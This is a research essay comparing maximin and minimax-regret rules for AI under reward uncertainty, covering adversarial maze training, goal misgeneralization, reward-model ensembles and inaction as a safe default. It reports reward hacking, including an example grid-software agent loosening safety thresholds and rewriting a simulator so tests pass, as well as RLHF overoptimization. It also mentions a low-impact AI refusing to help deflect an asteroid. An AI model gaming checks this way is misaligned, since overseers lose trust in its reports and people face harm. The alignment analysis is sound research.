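Sadler's reply seems right as a comparison of the two rules, but the regret rule sometimes fails for reasons beyond a single uninformative patient. Stoye shows that unless the planner assumes some link between patients with different characteristics, the rule uses only a group's own data to choose for that group. If the characteristic is continuous, such as exact age, almost no future patient matches a past one, so the rule uses no data. A system that learned the reward of each state separately would likewise have no data to use for a state that nobody had rated.

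Whether the planner uses the evidence also depends on what they want to improve. Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov (2026), in *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples*, study a planner who cares about a quantile of patients' outcomes, such as the median, and already knows that quantile for untreated patients. Regardless of the trial results, the only minimax-regret rule is never to treat if the known quantile is above 1/2, and always treating is optimal if it is below 1/2.

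A further difficulty arises when no amount of data can settle the question, as with reward functions that always produce the same observed behaviour. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that, in problems of this kind with normally distributed errors, no rule is dominated, so the planner can't reject a rule that ignores the data for being dominated. If the data leave enough unresolved, infinitely many rules minimize the largest regret. These rules use the data, but two of them may recommend different actions after the same result, and the criterion doesn't determine which to follow.

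### A signal that maximin follows

Maximin doesn't always ignore evidence. The forum post that proposed worst-case choice for low-impact AI gives an example with two utility functions, v1 and v2, and three outcomes. The first outcome is worth 5 under v1 and 0 under v2, and the second is the reverse. The third is a compromise worth 3 under both. Before choosing, the system sees a signal that indicates the correct function 75% of the time.

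Without the signal, a maximin chooser takes the compromise. Following the signal earns 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 on average under either function, so the chooser follows it. This beats the compromise only if the signal is right more than 60% of the time. The system needs the probability of each signal under each function, but not prior probabilities for v1 and v2.

If we add a third function that gives every outcome 0, every policy has a lowest value of 0, so following the signal ties with ignoring it. If the third function instead gives the compromise 0.1 and the other outcomes 0, a maximin chooser strictly prefers to ignore the signal. A minimax-regret chooser follows the signal in both cases, because the largest regret is 1.25 for following it and 2 for always taking the compromise.

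The example also depends on fixing the policy before the signal arrives. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) discusses a local strategy, in which the system waits for the observation and then picks the action with the best worst case over the hypotheses that are still possible. After a signal for v1, v2 is still possible, so the first outcome could be worth 0 and the system takes the compromise. It would do the same if the signal were right 99% of the time. A local maximin chooser changes its action only when evidence rules out a hypothesis entirely.

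### When evidence can help

For a policy fixed in advance, the two cases differ in the best value that the system could achieve under each hypothesis. With finitely many hypotheses, some possible evidence would improve maximin's guarantee exactly when

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{R\in\mathcal{R}}V(\pi,R)\;<\;\min_{R\in\mathcal{R}}\max_{\pi}V(\pi,R)$$

where π ranges over policies that use no evidence, including random mixtures. The left side is what maximin can guarantee without evidence. The right side is what it could guarantee if the system were told which hypothesis is correct. If they are equal, then under some hypothesis even the best action earns no more than the existing guarantee, and evidence can't raise the worst case. If the right side is higher, sufficiently accurate evidence helps.

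With v1 and v2 alone, the two sides are 3 and 5. Adding the all-zero function makes both sides 0. Both are −1 for the ladder and one half in Manski's example. The next table shows the same test applied to the sets from earlier sections, with mixtures allowed. D makes every action worth −100, and H makes every action worth −100 except N, which is worth −99.

| Admitted set | Guaranteed value, no evidence | Guaranteed value, perfect evidence | Largest regret, no evidence | Largest regret, perfect evidence |
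|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, R2 | 4.46 | 5 | 3.23 | 0 |
| R1, R2, D | −100 | −100 | 3.23 | 0 |
| R1, R2, H | −99 | −99 | 3.23 | 0 |
| R1, R2, −R1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| R1, R2 and all their weighted averages | 4.46 | 4.46 | 3.23 | 0 |

Perfect evidence reduces regret to 0, so it has value under minimax regret unless one action is already best under every hypothesis. Under maximin, it has value only in the first row. A maximin system with D or H in its set would gain nothing, by its own measure, from asking its designers which goal they meant.

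The last row is the most troubling for maximin because none of its hypotheses is bleak. Adding averages doesn't change what a maximin system chooses without evidence, but it removes the value of learning. In the forum post's example, the equal average of v1 and v2 gives the first two outcomes 2.5 and the compromise 3. No option earns more than 3 under this average, so maximin takes the compromise and ignores the signal. By Grand-Clément's result, the same is true of any closed and bounded set that contains all the weighted averages of its members. A designer who adds every weighted average of two goals therefore gives a maximin system no reason to find out which goal is correct.

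### Evidence the system already has

Even when the condition holds, evidence is useless if it is equally likely under every hypothesis. Learning from behaviour has this problem when the set contains both R and −R. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner makes a person's behaviour as likely under −R as under R, so watching the person for longer doesn't help.

The forum post's own proposal has a related problem. Its system evaluates every policy given a record of what is already known about the world. According to the post, this record should be as full as possible, because the guarantee that no utility function loses relative to shutting down is only as good as the information behind it. If the designers know something the system doesn't, they may expect harm from an action that looks harmless to the system. If the record contains too little, the system might also favour v1 over v2 in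 the actual world and compensate by favouring v2 in another possible world.

But a full record can already contain whatever the next signal would reveal. Suppose that, given the record, the signal is equally likely to point either way whichever function is correct. Following it then earns 2.5 under both functions, and maximin goes back to choosing the compromise. In the extreme case, the record leaves nothing to learn about the utility function. The post calls this a serious problem and finds no clear way to avoid it without weakening the safety guarantee.

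## What happened when agents were trained against the worst case

Some experiments with worst-case training keep the reward function fixed and vary the environment. An agent learns to cross mazes or move a simulated robot while another program chooses the mazes or the disturbances. Other experiments vary the reward, for example by training a language model to raise the lowest score its responses get from several learned reward models. The Lavaland robot, which planned for the worst of its sampled reward functions, is in this second group.

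Experiments with mazes are relevant to reward hypotheses because the decision rules use the same kind of table, with mazes in place of hypotheses and policies in place of actions. A maze with an unreachable goal gives every policy a score of zero, so it has the same effect as D, the hypothesis under which every action is worth −100. But an agent can usually see which maze it is in and adjust, while a system with several reward hypotheses can't see which one is correct. The agent also learns by trial and error, so it learns nothing from a maze that never gives a reward, whereas a planner can compare values without collecting any reward.

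### Mazes that nobody can finish

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), Dennis, Jaques and colleagues trained a neural network, the adversary, to build mazes for an agent. The adversary placed the agent, the goal and up to 50 blocks on a grid with 169 free squares. The agent saw only a small patch around itself. It earned between 0.1 and 1 for reaching the goal, with more for arriving sooner, and 0 for failing.

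In the maximin version, the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's, so its simplest strategy is to wall off the goal. Once the set of possible mazes includes one with the goal walled off, every policy has the same worst case, a reward of 0. In training, the agent then stops getting any reward to learn from, so its behaviour depends on what it had already learned.

Dennis and colleagues' own method, PAIRED, adds a second agent, the antagonist, which tries the same mazes. The method estimates the first agent's regret as the antagonist's best result over several attempts minus the first agent's average result:

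$$\text{Regret}\approx\max_{\tau^A}U(\tau^A)-\mathbb{E}_{\tau^P}\left[U(\tau^P)\right]$$

Here $\tau^A$ and $\tau^P$ are attempts by the antagonist and the first agent, and $U$ is the reward for an attempt. The adversary and the antagonist both earn this difference. If the goal is walled off, both agents score 0 and the adversary earns nothing, so it has to build mazes the antagonist can solve.

The bonus for speed also affects which solvable mazes earn the adversary the most. Suppose the first agent fails in two mazes, and the antagonist finishes one in 25 steps and the other in 50, out of a limit of 250. The adversary earns 0.91 for the first maze and 0.82 for the second. It therefore does best with the easiest maze that the first agent can't yet solve, so the mazes get harder as the agent improves.

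Dennis and colleagues also prove that minimizing the largest regret yields a policy that succeeds in every environment where success is possible. This requires three assumptions:

- Every outcome counts as either a success or a failure, and every success is worth more than every failure.
- The gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the range of values within either group.
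- Some single policy succeeds wherever success is possible.

The proof compares a policy that succeeds wherever it can with one that fails somewhere it could have succeeded. In every environment, the first policy's regret is smaller than the gap, because it can only fall short of a better success or a milder failure. The second policy's regret is at least as large as the gap in the environment where it fails, so the rule can't choose it.

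Maximin lacks this property, as an example from the same paper illustrates. In the example, scores of 75 or more count as success, and scores of 0 or less count as failure.

| Policy | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Second | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Maximin gives up 100 points in environment 1 to avoid losing one point in environment 2, where no policy can succeed. Averaging can also go wrong. Suppose there are five environments. One policy scores 75 in all of them, and five others each score 100 in four environments and 0 in the fifth, with each failing in a different environment. At equal odds, the five risky policies average 80, so averaging rejects the one policy that always succeeds. Minimax regret selects it, since its largest regret is 25 and theirs is 100.

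Reward uncertainty tends to break the last assumption. In the earlier example, A, B and N each had a disaster of their own, so no single action avoided disaster under every hypothesis, and the theorem doesn't apply there.

A second theorem concerns PAIRED itself. The first agent has a minimax-regret policy if training settles at a point where no player can gain by changing its policy alone and the adversary and antagonist can't gain by changing theirs together. Dennis and colleagues note that learning with several agents may never settle. Versions that estimated regret from a population of agents broke the coordination between adversary and antagonist, and did worse.

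The agents were then tested on hand-designed mazes, with ten attempts for each of five training runs. PAIRED agents solved a labyrinth in 40% of attempts and a harder maze in 18%. Agents trained by maximin solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither. All the methods did well on easier tests, such as a grid with fewer blocks than in training, though maximin was clearly worse on a grid with 50 blocks. PAIRED's success rates on the hard mazes are modest, but much higher than those of the other methods.

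A test with a simulated one-legged robot produced a similar failure. An adversary pushed on the robot's joints, and the limit on its strength rose over the first 300 rounds of training from a tenth of the robot's strength to equal it. At full strength, the maximin adversary drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there. The regret adversary had the same strength but kept the task possible.

Training on regret needs some solvable mazes to start from. In one variant, the adversary went through the grid square by square, choosing whether to place a block on each. The mazes that agents trained this way solved had an average path of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the usual method. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained adversary of this kind builds mostly impossible mazes, where both agents score 0 and the adversary learns nothing from the estimated regret.

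In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues used maximin training with an adversary that stored mazes and replayed the ones where the agent earned least. For most training mixtures, about 80% of the stored mazes had no route to the goal, compared with about 18% of the randomly generated mazes that made up most of the training supply. The agents did badly even on ordinary mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think this was mainly because the adversary found mazes where the agent never got any reward, whether or not a better agent could have.

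These results are good evidence that maximin training fails when the set contains hopeless environments. They are weaker evidence about maximin as a rule for choosing between known values, since the agents failed partly because they had nothing to learn from.

### Regret that training cannot reduce

Training to minimize the largest regret can also stall. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a T-shaped maze with a goal at the end of one arm, where the agent can't see which arm. The reward is 1 for choosing the correct arm and −1 for the wrong one. The best the agent can do is choose at random, which averages 0. An agent that knew where the goal was would get 1, so the regret is 1 and no training can lower it.

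Suppose the set also contains ordinary mazes worth at most 0.9. The agent's regret in those can't exceed 0.9, so the adversary always picks the T-mazes. The agent keeps training on T-mazes, where it can only guess at random, and may never learn to cross an ordinary maze. A policy that guesses at random in the T-mazes and fails everywhere else still minimizes worst-case regret. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

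Minimax regret has a problem similar to maximin's. An unsolvable maze makes maximin indifferent between policies because no policy can score above 0 there. A T-maze does the same to minimax regret because no policy can get its regret below 1. In both cases, one part of the set determines the worst case, so differences between policies on the rest don't affect the choice.

The proposed repair applies the rule repeatedly:

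1. Find a policy with the smallest largest regret, and note which mazes the adversary uses against it.
2. Fix what the policy does in every situation that can arise in those mazes, where a situation means everything the agent has seen and done so far.
3. Remove those mazes from the set and minimize the largest regret over the rest, changing the policy only in the situations that remain free.
4. Repeat until no mazes are left.

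In the example, the first round fixes the agent's policy in the T-mazes as a coin toss and removes those mazes from training, and the second round trains the agent on ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues prove that the policy's worst-case regret stays as low as possible throughout. Its regret in the removed mazes stays the same, and its worst-case regret over the remaining mazes never rises.

The repair doesn't change what the agent does in earlier situations, because recalculating regret in each new situation can undo the guarantee. For example, suppose an agent bets 100 dollars on which of two environments it is in, after seeing a sign that is right 99% of the time. A policy that follows the sign wins 98 dollars on average in either environment, 2 less than a perfectly informed agent, so its regret is 2. But an agent that waits for the sign and then minimizes its largest regret treats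 both environments as still possible, so it tosses a coin, which wins 0 dollars on average and has a regret of 100. A maximin chooser that waits for a signal before deciding ignores the signal for the same reason.

The experiments compared the repaired method, ReMiDi, with an ordinary regret method that stored and replayed high-regret mazes. Both calculated regret exactly instead of estimating it. When T-mazes made up half the supply of training mazes, the ordinary method trained almost entirely on them and did poorly on a standard set of test mazes. ReMiDi moved on to ordinary mazes and did much better on the test set.

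In another test, the agent had to find the one correct lever among 64. The adversary could show the agent the answer or hide it, and hiding it multiplied the rewards by ten. With the answer hidden, both methods found the correct lever about 1 time in 64, the best possible rate. With the answer shown, ReMiDi always chose correctly, while the ordinary method's choices were close to random because it had almost never trained on that case. Both policies still minimized the largest regret.

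For four simulated robots, the adversary could either disturb the robot's movements as it walked or demand an arbitrary action the robot could not know. The table gives each robot's average score when it later had to walk without disturbances.

| Robot | Ordinary regret | Maximin | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

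Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that they designed these tests to contain regret that can't be reduced, and that stagnation had not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well in every maze. Another is that earlier methods estimated regret imperfectly, so the adversary didn't reliably find the worst mazes.

When the uncertainty is over reward hypotheses, some regret is usually irreducible. A system choosing between A and B can't see whether R1 or R2 is correct, much as the agent in the T-maze can't see which arm holds the goal. Even if the system randomizes between A and B, its largest regret can't fall below about 3.23. Repeated regret minimization needs situations that the agent can tell apart, and a system that makes a single choice without any observations has only one situation, so the first round would fix its whole policy and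 leave nothing to refine. The method should help more when the system acts many times and some of its situations don't involve the disputed part of the reward.

### Agents that learn the wrong goal

The regret experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues study goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays capable but pursues a goal its designer didn't intend. For example, a mouse trained in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. Both habits earn almost the same reward until the cheese moves.

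Training that maximizes average reward can allow a mouse to always go to the corner, rather than to the cheese, if the cheese is rarely elsewhere. Suppose rewards are scaled so that every policy earns between 0 and 1, and 1% of the training mazes have the cheese outside the corner. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most one point in each of those mazes, or at most 0.01 on average. If training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may end with this mouse. If the mouse later meets only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, it may get no reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such a policy can exist when the fraction of these mazes is no larger than the amount by which training may fall short of the best average. They don't show how often training would find it.

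They also prove that regret training rules this policy out. In their main setting the mouse sees the whole maze, so one policy can be best in every maze, and the lowest achievable maximum regret is 0. If training comes within 0.01 of that, the mouse falls short of the best possible score by at most 0.01 in every maze, and therefore in any mixture of mazes it meets later.

When the agent sees only part of its situation, the guarantee weakens by the amount of regret that no policy can avoid. For R1 and R2, that amount would be the 3.23 mentioned above. The theorem also assumes that the reward signal is reliable in the rare mazes, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly those cases. Regret training therefore helps an agent learn a correctly specified goal, but it doesn't determine which reward hypothesis is correct.

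The experiments used three small grid worlds. In the first, the cheese is usually in the corner, and in the second it is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and training usually has few keys and many chests, so a mouse that only collects keys does well. The fraction of training mazes that broke these patterns ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Training on random mazes represented the average-reward method. Two methods represented the regret approach. One stored and replayed high-regret mazes, and the more advanced one, ACCEL, also made altered copies of them.

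When trained on random mazes, the mouse learned the wrong goal unless telling mazes, which distinguish the right goal from the wrong one, made up about 10% of training in the corner and keys worlds, or about 1% in the dish world. A mouse that learned the wrong goal still did well in ordinary mazes and pursued that goal competently in telling ones. In the corner world, every regret method taught the mouse the right goal when 1% of the training mazes were telling. ACCEL, when it could use the true best score for each maze, taught the right goal in all three worlds at every fraction above zero, including one telling maze in 100,000.

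In the dish world, 1.5 billion training steps on random mazes helped less in the rarest cases than 200 million steps with most of the regret methods. The form of the input also affected robustness. The network received the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once. When it received the dish's position only once, all the methods were fairly robust, including random training.

The regret methods missed the minimax-regret policy when telling mazes were so rare that the adversary hardly ever found one to store, and when there were none at all (0%). A version of ACCEL that could move the cheese anywhere solved this problem, even at 0%, but only because its edits could create the missing mazes.

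The other failures came from errors in estimating regret. Outside a simple grid world, the best possible score is usually unknown, so one version used the highest score the agent had achieved in each maze. In the keys world, an agent rarely does well by chance when chests are scarce, so the estimates of both the best score and the regret were too low. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than training on random mazes. Regret between reward hypotheses would be underestimated in the same way if the system failed to find the best policy under one of them, and that hypothesis would then seem to matter less than it does.

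### The lowest of several reward models

The language-model experiments are a closer test of worst-case choice over reward hypotheses because they vary the reward. Developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of responses, then train the language model to score well on it. After a while, people begin to like the responses less even though the score keeps rising, a case of Goodhart's law called overoptimization.

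*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tests the average, the minimum and the disagreement penalty with five reward models. A much larger reward model stands in for human raters, labeling the comparisons used to train the small models and scoring the final responses. In some runs, 25% of the labels are deliberately wrong, to imitate disagreement between human raters. The five models learn from the same data and differ only in their random starting values and the order of the examples.

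In one part of the study, the language model was not trained further. It generated up to 12,500 responses to a prompt, and the one with the highest combined score from several reward models was kept. Combining the scores by average, by minimum, or with a penalty for disagreement beat using a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the average still led to overoptimization, while the minimum and the disagreement penalty did not.

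The other part trains the language model by reinforcement learning. The minimum reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, for moving away from the starting model. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

Training against the minimum changed the language model's behaviour. With the small penalty, it prevented overoptimization without a notable loss of quality, whereas a model held close to its starting point by the large penalty scored worse. It is harder to judge whether the responses became blander, because the main results are scores from the large reward model, which can give a bland response and a livelier one the same score. The paper does warn that taking the minimum can reduce performance because it is so conservative.

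This isn't surprising, because five models trained on the same comparisons are unlikely to include a constant reward function or one that is the reverse of another. They agree about most ordinary responses and disagree mainly about unusual ones, where taking the minimum is useful. The experiment therefore shows that worst-case choice can work with a narrow set of reward functions, but it provides little evidence about a broad one.

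*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) keeps its set narrow differently, by considering only reward functions in a region around the one that best fits the comparisons. It uses the worst of these so that the language model doesn't rely too much on reward estimates for unfamiliar responses. A small region excludes reversed and constant functions.

A narrow set has the opposite weakness to a broad one, because its members can share a mistake. If all five models give 5 to a response that is really worth −10, the minimum is also 5. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that even ensembles whose members had different initial training don't eliminate this problem, because every member shares some failures. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) let the reward models share most of one network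 and differ only in a final layer. This performed similarly to a full ensemble with much less memory and training time, but models that share a network seem more likely to share its errors.

A designer who wants to catch mistakes that the candidate reward functions share has to include functions that disagree more. Including them brings the set closer to the conditions under which maximin is indifferent between options or chooses inaction.

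### The penalty for leaving the starting model

The penalty also determines what happens in a tie. If the combined reward for response $a$ is $r(a)$ and the starting model gives it probability $\pi_0(a)$, then the training objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times a measure of distance from the starting model, the KL divergence. The best policy for this objective is

$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

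The symbol ∝ means that the right side must be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. With a shared disaster in the set, the exponential factor is the same for every response and cancels out, so the tie leaves the starting model's behaviour unchanged here.

The penalty also reduces the effect of small differences between options. In the earlier example, estimation error put A 0.01 above N and 0.03 above B under D, and maximin chose A. If the starting model takes each option a third of the time, the new policy takes A about 71% of the time with β = 0.01, but only about 36% of the time with β = 0.2.

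Barla and colleagues combine the minimum over their ensemble with this penalty. With their worst-case reward in the formula, the probability of each response is proportional to the lowest probability that any model in the ensemble gives it, after adjusting for each model's zero point. A response is therefore likely only if every model makes it fairly likely.

That could produce bland responses. Suppose three models each put 80% on a different favourite, 5% on each of the other two favourites, and 10% on a generic answer. If the adjustments are equal, the lowest probabilities are 5% for each favourite and 10% for the generic answer. Rescaling them to sum to 100% gives the generic answer 40%, whereas averaging the three models would give it 10%. This example follows from the formula and is not evidence of how often real ensembles disagree in this way.

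Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, connect the size of the penalty with the amount of pessimism. They start from a probability distribution over rewards for each response and derive a single effective reward:

$$\tilde r=-\beta\,\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

The average, the minimum and the disagreement penalty are all limits or approximations of this formula. If R1 and R2 are equally likely, the effective reward at β = 1 is about −1.3 for A and 4.4 for B, fairly close to their lowest values of −2 and 4. At β = 100 it is about 3.8 for A and 4.5 for B, close to their averages of 4 and 4.5. So on this account, the minimum makes sense when the penalty is weak, and something closer to the average makes sense when it is strong.

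With the penalty in place, the starting model largely serves as a null action, because the system returns to it when the reward models provide no usable guidance. Unlike a refusal or a shutdown, the starting model still answers every prompt, and if some of its answers are harmful, a tie preserves them.

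## Whether doing nothing is a safe default

Doing nothing can mean falling back on a starting model, staying in the current state, sending no command at each step, shutting down, never having been deployed, or refusing a request. The earlier tables use a single null action, N, for all of these, but these options can have very different results.

### Inaction in a moving car

Suppose a system is driving a car at 100 km/h towards a bend while the person in the driver's seat reads.

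| Kind of inaction | What it means in the car | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in the current state | The car can't hold its position at that speed, so the nearest equivalent is an emergency stop in the lane | Another car may hit it from behind |
| Sending no command | The system doesn't steer, brake or accelerate | The car leaves the road at the bend |
| Shutting down | The car does whatever its makers built it to do without the system | Anything from a controlled stop to a crash |
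| Never having been deployed | The person would have been driving | An ordinary journey |
| Refusing | The system declines the trip, or declines to go on | Harmless on the driveway, much like shutting down at 100 km/h |

A system can compare its options with a world where it was never deployed, but it can't choose that world. If the designer gives that world a value of 0 and the system is already driving a car at speed, every available option may score below 0, including shutting down.

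Researchers who study side effects, meaning damage that a system does on the way to its goal, have had to choose between these kinds of inaction. Many of their methods subtract a penalty from the reward when the system changes its surroundings. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the general form as

$$R(s_t)=R_{\text{spec}}(s_t)-\lambda\,d(s_t,b_t)$$

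Here $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward the designer wrote, $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, and $b_t$ is the state that inaction would have produced. $d$ measures the distance between the two states, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The designer can compute $b_t$ by assuming the system has done nothing since the start of the run, or that it does nothing only in the latest step.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, instead use as their baseline the world where nobody managed to turn the AI on. They give that world a small but real probability by imagining that the switch-on signal has to cross an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Lindner and colleagues point out that this differs from a system that is on and does nothing, because a system's presence alone can change things. The person in the car, for example, is reading only because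 the system is there.

### The guarantee from shutting down

The forum post that proposed worst-case choice for low-impact AI gives shutting down a value of 0 under every hypothesis. Since shutting down is always available, the policy π that maximin picks satisfies

$$V(\pi,R)-V(N,R)\ge 0\quad\text{for every }R\in\mathcal{R}$$

If the admitted set contains the correct reward function and the system's estimates are right, the designer expects to lose nothing by letting the system run instead of shutting it down immediately.

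Rescaling a hypothesis doesn't change this floor at 0, because multiplying all the hypothesis's values by a positive number never turns a gain into a loss. Minimax regret has no such floor, and it selected the action worth 1,000 under R1 and −500 under R2.

People who want this guarantee can tolerate an idle system. If the admitted set is so broad that only shutting down meets the floor, the designers lose the benefits they hoped for, but they can try a narrower set. The post makes a more modest version of this point, that a system that can only shut down at least does not lower any utility in expectation.

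But the guarantee only concerns expected value, so a policy can meet it and still carry a serious risk. For example, a policy with a 99% chance of gaining 1 point and a 1% chance of losing 90 meets the guarantee because it gains 0.09 points on average.

### The world without the system as the line between benefit and harm

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives more support to the idea that the world without the system is the right comparison. It defines baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$ as the value that people can expect if nobody deploys the agent. A deployed agent is harmful if it does worse than this and beneficial if it does better. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy object to using the best achievable value as the only yardstick, because an agent can fall far short of the best and still help. In the original table, for example, B has a regret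 of 6 under R1 although it is 4 points better than doing nothing.

Falling below baseline value isn't enough for a catastrophe, since a robot that knocks over a vase does that too. The definition therefore adds orthogonal value, $V^{\perp}$, which is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. Performance $V$ is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

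$$V\le \eta V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}$$

At η = 1, the agent has undone all the good in the present world and its expected future. In an example on a 48-by-48 grid, people want the world to be near one square and far from another. They have already moved it near the good square and would keep moving it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from past progress and 3.7 from expected improvements. The orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has undone half of the baseline value.

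This supports N as a zero point, but it doesn't support worst-case choice. Marklund and colleagues average over everything the designer is uncertain about, including the correct reward function. At even odds, the action worth 1,000 under R1 and −500 under R2 is therefore beneficial by their definition, but the shutdown guarantee rules it out. They also acknowledge contrived cases in which the definition fails because human activity has made the world worse than a random one. Most people would agree that such cases are unusual for the world as a whole, but they are less unusual for a single company or machine that is heading for a breakdown.

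### When ignorance does better than effort

The companion paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), compares an agent that acts blindly with one that works hard towards a poor goal. It calls a policy uninformed if it carries no information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary reward function would rearrange the world to suit that function.

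Another of their examples is an agent that writes software for an energy grid. If it does nothing, the staff keep running the grid as they do now. If it maximizes a score based on outage counts and simulation tests, it can loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and rewrite the simulator so that the tests still pass. That risks a blackout far worse than the small outages it prevented.

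Their theorem states how much a proxy (the reward function that the agent actually maximizes) must reveal about the true reward before a very capable agent can safely maximize it:

$$\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\;d_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\text{Bern}(V^{\dagger})\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\overline V+\overline\sigma/2)\right)$$

The left side is the information the proxy $\hat r$ contains about the true reward $r^*$. On the right, $V^{\dagger}$ is the lowest acceptable performance. $\overline V$ and $\overline\sigma$ are the mean and spread of the true reward when the agent maximizes the best reward function someone could choose without any information. Bern($x$) is a coin that lands heads with probability $x$, and $d_{\text{KL}}$ measures how different two such coins are. The number $p$ is the largest chance a capable agent would have of bringing about any particular outcome if it tried.

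If the proxy contains less information than this, the agent performs below $V^{\dagger}$, and an uninformed policy would have done better. The result depends on several conditions:

- The designer supplies the proxy once, before the agent learns about its environment, and the agent then maximizes it as well as anyone could.
- The proxy and the true reward judge only outcomes, not how the agent brought them about.
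- The true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent of each other and of what the agent can achieve.
- Uninformed policies do well enough to stay above $V^{\dagger}$.

The independence condition is doubtful for real preferences, because someone who learns that a blackout is bad in one town can guess that it is bad in the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a reward, and argue that the required information would still be enormous. This extension assumes that an agent able to reach one outcome in a group can reach them all. If some outcomes are easier to reach than others, the agent needs to reach only the easiest, so a large group is easier to reach than a typical member and the bound shrinks.

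The size of the bound also depends heavily on the inputs. With $V^{\dagger}=0.5$, $\overline V+\overline\sigma/2=0.01$ and $p$ equal to one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, a small file. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers because an outcome for the coding agent is a full history of prompts, data and logs. Describing a single safe outcome could take terabytes, and the agent would need millions or billions of alternatives in case the preferred ones were out of reach. It is an open question how close real tasks come to those numbers.

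The condition on uninformed policies matters most here, because it assumes that acting blindly is fairly safe. That is plausible for the grid, where the staff keep things running, but an untrained network driving a car would crash. The condition can also fail for the grid if the provider lays off its engineers once the agent seems reliable. Inaction tends to be safe while someone else keeps the situation stable, and it becomes dangerous once people rely on the system to do that.

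Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that doing nothing is better than maximizing a poor proxy. A further theorem in the same paper adds a penalty for moving away from the best uninformed policies, much like the KL penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting behaviour. However little information the proxy has to carry, some proxy and some penalty weight let the agent beat the best uninformed policies, provided that those policies sometimes differ in true value. The theorem proves that a good weight exists but doesn't help the designer find it.

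### When the null action is dangerous

Lindner and colleagues accept that inaction is safe for systems like a cleaning robot, but warn that it can be disastrous in tasks that need continuous control, such as driving a car on a highway. Measuring inaction from the start of the run doesn't always help, because the system may have taken over from a human driver when the car was already moving. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, extend the point to any task in which a sudden interruption does harm.

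A dangerous null action also weakens the shutdown guarantee. Suppose that, under both hypotheses, shutting down in the car leads to a crash worth −100 and scraping another car is worth −60, while driving on normally is worth 4 under R1 and 5 under R2. Measured from the crash, scraping the other car scores 40, so it meets the guarantee. Maximin still picks driving on, which scores at least 104, but the guarantee now excludes only actions worse than the crash. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes the same flaw in side-effect penalties, where the agent is not penalized for damage that would also have happened if it had sent no command.

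They suggest a better default for the car, such as following the road, but find it hard to define one in a way that works for every task. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a policy known to be safe, but warn that this takes time and isn't always feasible. In 2021 they considered designing such a policy an open problem for continuous control.

Critics can point out that a designer who knows how to write a safe default already knows part of what the reward function was meant to capture, but that part is much smaller than the whole. To specify a safe stop for a car, the designer needs to know how to slow down and pull over, but not where the passenger wants to go or how much a late arrival matters. This defense of safe defaults therefore works best for machines that have a recognized safe stop, and less well for a system halfway through an operation on a patient.

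### Harm from leaving things alone

Armstrong and Levinstein give an example in which an asteroid is heading for Earth and people ask a low-impact AI to aim a laser at it. The AI won't do it, because a world that survives is very different from the world in which the AI was never on. They propose using two AIs, each computing one coordinate and considering only the worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so supplying a correct coordinate changes little. Together the two AIs deflect the asteroid. The method fails if either AI can observe that the other is on.

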